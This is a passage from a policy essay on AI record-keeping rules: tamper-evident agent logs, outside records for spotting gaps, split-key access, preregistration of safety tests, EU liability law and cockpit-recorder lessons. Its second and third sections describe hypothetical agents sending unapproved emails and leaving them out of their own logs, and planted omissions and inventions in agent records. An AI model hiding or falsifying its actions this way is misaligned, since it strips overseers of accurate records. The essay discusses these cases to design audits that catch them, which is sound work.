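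The outsider needs a separate record to check against, even if nobody rewrites the log. If the firm deletes the last two entries, 3 and 4, the first two still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a safety system for AI-assisted genetic design that addresses this by letting auditors check a log against a separately held copy of the latest fingerprint and the number of entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish fingerprints of whole batches on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite. In their tests, the full system detected every edit, deletion and reordering with no false alarms.

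But suppose the agent sent the message and never logged it. "Finished the summary" would become entry 3, pointing correctly to c4, and every fingerprint would match. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their goals for this reason. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves the point by comparing two histories. In one, an agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In the other, it also sends an unapproved email that it doesn't log. The agent's log is identical in both, so nobody can tell them apart by examining it.

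### A second record

To find an event missing from a log, an auditor has to compare the log with a record that someone else made. In an example Zhao constructed, an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three external emails, but the company's mail gateway shows four. The extra email doesn't prove that the agent hid anything, since a person might have used the same account, but the auditor now knows where to look.

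*Hearsay* (2026) applies this idea to the software that runs an agent. A separate program logs every request to the model and every reply. If an exchange appears only in the outside log, it was left out of the agent's own record, and if it appears only in the agent's record, it was invented or rewritten. Zhao reports that the outside log exposed all 28 omissions and inventions planted in a test, while a hash chain over the agent's own record exposed none.

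Consecutive numbering makes gaps easier to find. *HANSARD* (2026) describes a system that numbers every entry it records at points such as model or tool calls, so an auditor who finds entries 41 and 43 knows that 42 is missing. This works only on channels that the system monitors. For an ordinary chatbot, the provider's bill could serve as a crude second record, which an auditor could compare with the department's log without reading any conversations. If the bill shows 500 requests and the log contains 430, someone should explain the other 70.

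### Who can open the contents

An outside organisation that held the contents of the records could stop their owner from destroying them, but it would also become a target for thieves, as the break-in at TeleMessage showed. For most uses, the outside organisation should hold only fingerprints and counts of the records, while the owner keeps the encrypted contents. The outside organisation could then prove that a record had been deleted but could not restore its text. A complete outside copy is worth the added risk for a developer's most important safety tests, because the developer has the strongest reason to want bad results from those tests deleted.

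Splitting the decryption key can prevent any one party from reading the records alone. A department, a regulator and an independent trustee might each hold a part, with any two parts enough to open a record. The department could not block an investigation by refusing its part, and a thief who stole one part could read nothing. Two dishonest holders working together could still read everything, and losing two parts would make the records permanently unreadable. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that uses split keys for stored AI requests and outputs, and lets auditors confirm that a record exists without decrypting it.

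Bindschaedler and colleagues give each event its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive only those three keys. This protection depends on cooperation, because a court that obtained the key for a whole batch could open every event in it. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (2026) goes further by having an outside auditor run checks on encrypted data without reading it, though a human investigating an accident would still need to read the text.

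When the retention period ends, the organisation can erase the contents and leave the chain intact. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes such a log, which clears the encrypted text of old entries, marks them as erased and adds an entry recording the erasure. An auditor can still verify that each decision happened and what its outcome was.

### Explaining gaps and announcing tests

Some organisations will have good reasons to stop recording, such as a fault that exposes patients' data. The rule would allow this if they logged who switched recording off, when, why and until what date, and sent that entry to the outside holder the same day. Axon's planned audit trail for changes to Draft One's retention settings would supply part of this information. Failing to give an explanation would break the rule, so a regulator would not have to prove what the lost records contained. Staff could still give "privacy"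 as the reason every time, so a regulator would need to publish acceptable reasons and check a sample of entries.

The matching requirement for safety tests is registration. Before running a test that it intended to base a release decision on, a developer would tell a registry which version it would test, what it was looking for, how it would measure the result and what would count as failure. Afterwards it would report the result or explain why it had stopped the test. Zhao similarly requires anyone who claims that an agent follows a policy to decide which records are needed and how to judge them before seeing the verdict.

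Under a similar rule in medical research, leading journals have since 2005 refused to publish trials that researchers did not register before enrolling patients. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large US trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had begun registering their trials. Other changes in research may explain part of the fall, but a fall is what we would expect if registration stopped researchers from choosing their measure of success after seeing the data.

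Registration also has to be enforced. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre found in 2020 that only 41 per cent of trials covered by a US reporting law published their results by the legal deadline.

AI developers run far more tests than drug companies run trials, so registering every quick experiment would be unworkable. If quick experiments were exempt, a developer could rehearse a test privately and register it only after a good result. Event data from the developer's own computers would show the rehearsal if it covered unregistered tests too. Details of tests for dangerous abilities could help attackers, so the registry should keep them confidential.

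Registration also cannot make anyone run a test. By itself it might discourage testing, as disclosure duties can. A regulator would therefore need to specify a minimum set of tests for each kind of system and add tests as new dangers appeared.

### Can liability reach a log that never existed?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive attaches a consequence to missing evidence. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024) requires the maker of a defective product, including software, to compensate people for injury, damage to their property or loss of their personal files, even if the maker was careful. Under a correction published in May 2026, the directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026.

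An injured person must normally prove that the product was defective and caused the damage. If she has enough evidence to make her claim plausible, she can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". If the company fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective, although the company can try to prove otherwise.

This presumption probably does not cover logs that were never created, because they were never at the company's disposal. According to the directive's preamble, in the text published by the Council of the EU, a company may have to create a new document by compiling evidence it already has. This could mean turning raw logs into something readable, but the raw logs must exist. A company that deleted its logs before the claim could also argue that they were no longer at its disposal, and national courts will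 have to decide whether to accept that argument.

Another presumption, which comes closer, requires a court to presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The preamble includes products that lack a logging function required by law. For high-risk AI systems, however, the AI Act's logging requirement will not begin before December 2027. The preamble is also only a guide to interpretation, and it describes a product that cannot log, not one whose user switched the log off.

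A court must also presume that a defect existed, or that it caused the damage, if the injured person can show that this is likely but would find it excessively difficult to prove. Missing logs could create that difficulty, but they would also make it harder to show that the defect or its role in the damage was likely.

The directive is stricter with a company that avoided learning about a danger. A maker can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. The standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge, whatever the company itself knew, so a developer that skipped a well-known test cannot use its ignorance as a defence.

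These provisions would not help a rejected job applicant or a clinic that lost a grant, because the directive does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss. A retention rule would need its own presumption. If an organisation lacked a required record, a court would assume that the record would have supported the complaint unless the organisation showed otherwise. The presumption should not apply to an organisation that took reasonable care but lost its records in a fire or cyberattack. Many people will never sue, so a regulator should also be able to fine an organisation for missing records, as the SEC fined banks.

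### Lessons from the cockpit

People who know a log exists may stop asking candid questions, as Federal Reserve members did when they learned their words would be published. US airliners have carried cockpit voice recorders since 1966, and Congress addressed the same problem there by limiting who may hear the recordings.

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 1114*, the NTSB may not release a cockpit recording to the public. It must publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident, either at a public hearing or when it releases most of its other factual reports. The public can therefore read what the crew said about a failing engine without hearing the recording.

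The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 1154* also limits use in court. Someone suing an airline can obtain the recording only if a judge reviews it privately and finds that the published transcript is not enough for a fair trial. The judge must then limit its use to that case and access to people who need it. If it becomes evidence, it stays under seal. Separately, the FAA may not use a recording to fine a pilot or take away a licence.

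Pilots still objected to 25-hour recorders. Of the 114 comments the FAA received, 37 raised privacy concerns. Some pilots and unions feared leaks, discipline by employers or criminal prosecution. Others pointed out that a 25-hour recording would capture earlier flights unrelated to the accident. A few warned that crews would censor themselves and that poorer communication could cause mishaps, defeating the recorder's purpose.

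The FAA replied that the existing protections apply to a recording of any length, that nobody had reported the agency misusing one, and that the safety benefit outweighed the privacy concerns. It also conceded that it has no control over what an airline does with a returned recorder, which is a weak answer to pilots who mainly worry about their employer. It offered no measurements of whether longer recording makes crews speak less freely.

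A rule for AI logs should restrict access by employers as well as the public. A manager could open an employee's chats to investigate a complaint or an incident, but not to judge how often she asks basic questions. Officials' chats need less protection than pilots' cockpit conversations, because citizens have a right to know how the government reached a decision. An independent body could release the exchanges that influenced the decision and withhold the rest. Independence matters because public bodies usually make the first selection themselves when they answer information requests, whereas the NTSB, not the airline, chooses which parts of a cockpit transcript to publish.

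### Four gaps the rule should close

Under this rule, a police department using Draft One would have to keep the software's first draft, as California already requires, and the details an officer typed before generating it. An investigator could then see if the officer had supplied the claim that a man reached for his waistband. The department would keep this material for as long as it keeps the report. It could turn off this retention only by logging a reason, and avoiding "disclosure headaches" would not be an acceptable one.

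The federal grants officer who consulted a chatbot about two clinics would have to save the answer, because she relied on it in a decision. If the losing clinic complained before the retention period ended, the agency would have to preserve the exchange, and a reviewer could discover that the chatbot had misread the clinic's accounts. She would also have to state in her memo whether she had used AI. If she used a personal phone and lied in the memo, the rule would probably not catch her, although she would be taking a larger risk than she does now.

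The rule would work less well against the developer that skips a safety test of its prescription software. If the regulator's minimum set included dangerous drug combinations, the registry would have no entry for that test, and the regulator could ask why before patients used the product. A presumption of defect would also make the developer more likely to pay for harm, perhaps raising the chance above the 65 per cent at which testing became cheaper than not testing. But if nobody had thought to put the danger on the list, the registry would not show that a test was missing.

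A hospital could still insist that its AI provider store nothing, as long as the hospital kept the required records itself. Contracts would have to name the party responsible for each log, so that neither the hospital nor the provider could claim the other had it. Zero data retention would still protect patients from a break-in at the provider. The rule would not affect a private person who chose a service that keeps no chats.

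### Cost, other tools and state access

Storage is a small part of the cost that companies will object to. Bindschaedler and colleagues found that their full system added 512 bytes and 48 millionths of a second per event, so a million events would need about half a gigabyte. Publishing the fingerprints for 100,000 events cost $2.30. Their system is a prototype tested mostly on artificial workloads, and full text takes more space, especially when an agent works with images. Companies will probably spend more on staff time to decide which records the rule covers, answer requests and check what came back.

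Building recording into a product from the start costs less than adding it later. The FAA estimated that a 25-hour recorder would add at most $5,209 to the cost of a new aircraft, while buying one for an existing aircraft would cost about $25,000, not counting any installation problems. Congress still required airlines to replace the recorders in most existing airliners by 2030. A rule for AI could begin with new products and set a deadline for old ones, which would avoid the AI Act's open-ended exemption for many systems already on sale. Small organisations could comply most easily if vendors shipped products with the required settings switched on.

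A stronger objection is that people will move to tools that their organisation does not record, as bankers did. The rule reduces the temptation because it covers AI use whichever tool people choose, and an employer can help by making the approved chatbot at least as good as the alternatives. Comparing bills, network traffic and finished work with the logs would catch some evasion, but how much would remain is unknown. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) leaves whether such trails change behaviour at all to future field experiments, so a government could start in a few agencies and measure how much AI use disappears from the approved tools.

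The third objection is that governments will seek access to any store of records. A future government could demand the logs of a benefits office to find immigrants, or those of a hospital to find women who had sought abortions. Split keys do little against a government that can compel every holder to hand over its part. The law should forbid using the logs for unrelated investigations unless a judge approves, and should require the organisation to record each exception. But the best protection is to keep fewer records, because a government cannot obtain erased text even if a later legislature repeals these limits. This is why the rule exempts private chats, erases full text on a schedule and keeps only event data for routine work.
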